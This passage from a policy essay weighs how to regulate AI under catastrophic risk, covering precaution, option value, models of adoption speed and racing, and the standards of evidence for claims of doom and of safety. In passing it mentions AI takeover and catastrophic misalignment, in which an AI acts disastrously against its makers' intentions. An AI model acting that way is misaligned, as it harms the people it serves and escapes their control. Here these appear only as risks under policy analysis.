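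But the result of the multiplication depends on which possibilities are listed. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that uncertainty about people's options and the possible states of the world affects any such estimate. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds that one success may not protect people from the remaining dangers. Even if technical limits stopped any single AI from taking over, many ordinary systems could gradually weaken governments and economies, as banks' thin reserves did before the financial crisis, until a shock brought them down.

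Critics reply that this reasoning, like Pascal's wager, would let the tiniest chance of extinction justify any restriction. Someone could also use it to oppose a pause, by claiming a one-in-a-million chance that the pause would leave humanity without the AI it needed to stop a deadly pandemic. Two such claims give no guidance, because nobody can tell which probability is larger. This objection is strong against a story with no evidence behind it, but weaker against a risk of 3%, which is more than the 2% chance of an asteroid strike that astronomers took seriously in early 2025.

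Rules can do irreversible harm too, particularly by concentrating power. The Delphi experts rated concentration of power among the worst dangers, and thought safety measures would reduce it less than most of the others. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as more than 100 million deaths. A worldwide ban on AI that needed constant surveillance could replace one permanent disaster with another. This is a serious argument against giving a few officials or companies lasting control of AI, but it hardly applies to requiring companies to report incidents, because legislators can repeal that requirement.

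### Precaution against catastrophes

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before they have proof of it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of its best-known critics. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, he argues that people tend to trust whatever seems natural, even though natural things such as tobacco can be harmful. He also argues that they dislike losses more than they value gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would give up. The Philippine court's demand for full scientific certainty about Golden Rice fits this description well.

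Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, which fits the break-even formula. In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he argued that governments should pay special attention to catastrophic harms, even very unlikely ones, but should still count what a precaution costs and the dangers it creates.

Vredenburgh points out that a precautionary principle also needs someone to decide which choices to judge together. Suppose each release of a slightly better AI model carries a 0.1% risk of extinction and would bring enormous benefits. Someone judging one release at a time might approve every one. But after a hundred releases the total risk would be about 9.5%, and someone judging them all together would probably have stopped long before. The principle doesn't settle which view is right, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge choices one at a time, as they have with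 climate change. The same problem affects the year-of-delay calculation, because a company can always say that its next model adds almost nothing to the risk.

### The value of keeping options open

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nobody is working on safety, because people may learn whether the danger is real before they choose what to do. Economists call this benefit "option value". Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight Institute essay gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true chance, if nobody intervened, was always either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. Kapoor and Narayanan think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, is uncertain in the same way, so they want governments to treat gathering evidence as a policy goal in itself.

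Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model this idea in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that adopts it may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose they begin by thinking a disaster is as likely as not, and that if one is coming, it has roughly a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, they should put the chance that a disaster is still to come at about 27%, and after thirty years at about 5%. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

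In the model, people should usually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large, because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. When future gains grow quickly, a short delay also sacrifices little by comparison. But the model leaves out deaths that occur during the delay, which are the reason Bostrom's model favours shorter delays.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if people learn mainly through use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when people can reverse it, because it reveals harms sooner. As leaded petrol showed, though, people learn little from using a technology unless somebody independent measures the harm.

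People probably learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns in both ways and may care too little about harm to others. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator raises when the evidence allows. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed outcome whatever the company privately knows, and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. The rules on recombinant DNA worked much like this. The proof assumes that the regulator acts on the evidence, but in Japan's vaccine case the ministry had the evidence by the end of 2013 and did not act on it for eight years.

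A regulator could also test a system before the public gets it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. With open weights, the trial has to come before publication.

Competition can make option value worthless to a company even when it is large for humanity. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two rivals race to build AI as capable as people, and the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster would ruin both of them, whoever caused it. Each rival faces that loss whether it goes first or second, so a larger loss would deter neither. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster would not stop the race either. Sharing the winner's gains or making each company pay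 for the harm it risks could stop it.

Tan's result depends on each rival expecting the other to go ahead. If a company believes that waiting would make its rival wait too, the size of the possible disaster affects its decision again. This favors the joint halts that Bostrom and others discuss, and casts doubt on how much one company's restraint would achieve.

### Regulators who overestimate the danger

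A regulator who waits for evidence can still misread it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry mainly that analysts overlook disasters nobody has imagined, but they also consider a regulator who exaggerates a risk. They call a disaster a "red line event" if its expected harm is large enough to make a regulator ban or delay AI. If an alarming story leads the regulator to overestimate a disaster's probability, the expected harm could appear to cross that threshold.

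Their remedy is to have one group write the stories and another estimate the probabilities. The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, and the street corner and wind speed are specified. For AI, one team would write equally detailed disaster scenarios, and experienced underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. The underwriters could give a frightening story a probability close to zero. In the model, one exaggerated estimate does the most harm early on, when there are few others to balance it.

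This is a sensible way to keep a vivid story from passing for evidence. Requiring detail also helps, because each added detail is another thing that must happen for the disaster to occur. But the model's reassuring result assumes that underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets larger. That is doubtful for extinction, since underwriters have no past extinction claims to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues admit that imagined disasters offer no "reality check" on the estimates, and they call their treatment of exaggeration a first cut.

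### How much scrutiny each claim deserves

Skeptics have a good argument for holding claims of doom to a higher standard than claims of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who wants to stop others from publishing a model therefore owes them a better reason than someone who wants to leave them alone.

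The argument for testing safety claims harder is equally good. The people who make them often sell the product, as the Ethyl Corporation did, and may control the research that could prove them wrong. If they are mistaken about extinction, nobody will be able to correct the error.

At present neither kind of claim gets enough scrutiny. Swoboda and colleagues found that arguments against worrying about extinction appear mostly in the press and that academics have rarely examined them rigorously. Bareis and colleagues found that many of the academic papers on the other side made bold claims with weak support.

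It makes more sense to set the standard of evidence for a claim by the action it supports. Anthropic's warning about Mythos supported restricting the company's own product for a few months, and the published tests were enough to justify that, though they would not have justified 20-year prison terms for building advanced AI. The same applies to claims of safety. Lambert's view that an open release in April would have been "more or less fine" supported an irreversible action, and one quiet month was thin evidence for that. The seven-month study of leaded petrol might have justified a monitored trial in one city, but it was far too little evidence for selling the fuel nationwide.

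This approach helps less when both choices have enormous consequences, as with launching a superintelligence or banning it forever. Each side would need very strong evidence, and neither has it. In practice, the outcome would then depend on the default when neither side proves its case, as it did for leaded petrol and Golden Rice.

If officials had to publicly justify each renewal of a temporary halt, neither outcome would become the permanent default. Someone would still have to choose the length of each term. The best wait in Bostrom's model depends on the starting risk and the speed of safety research, and nobody has measured either.
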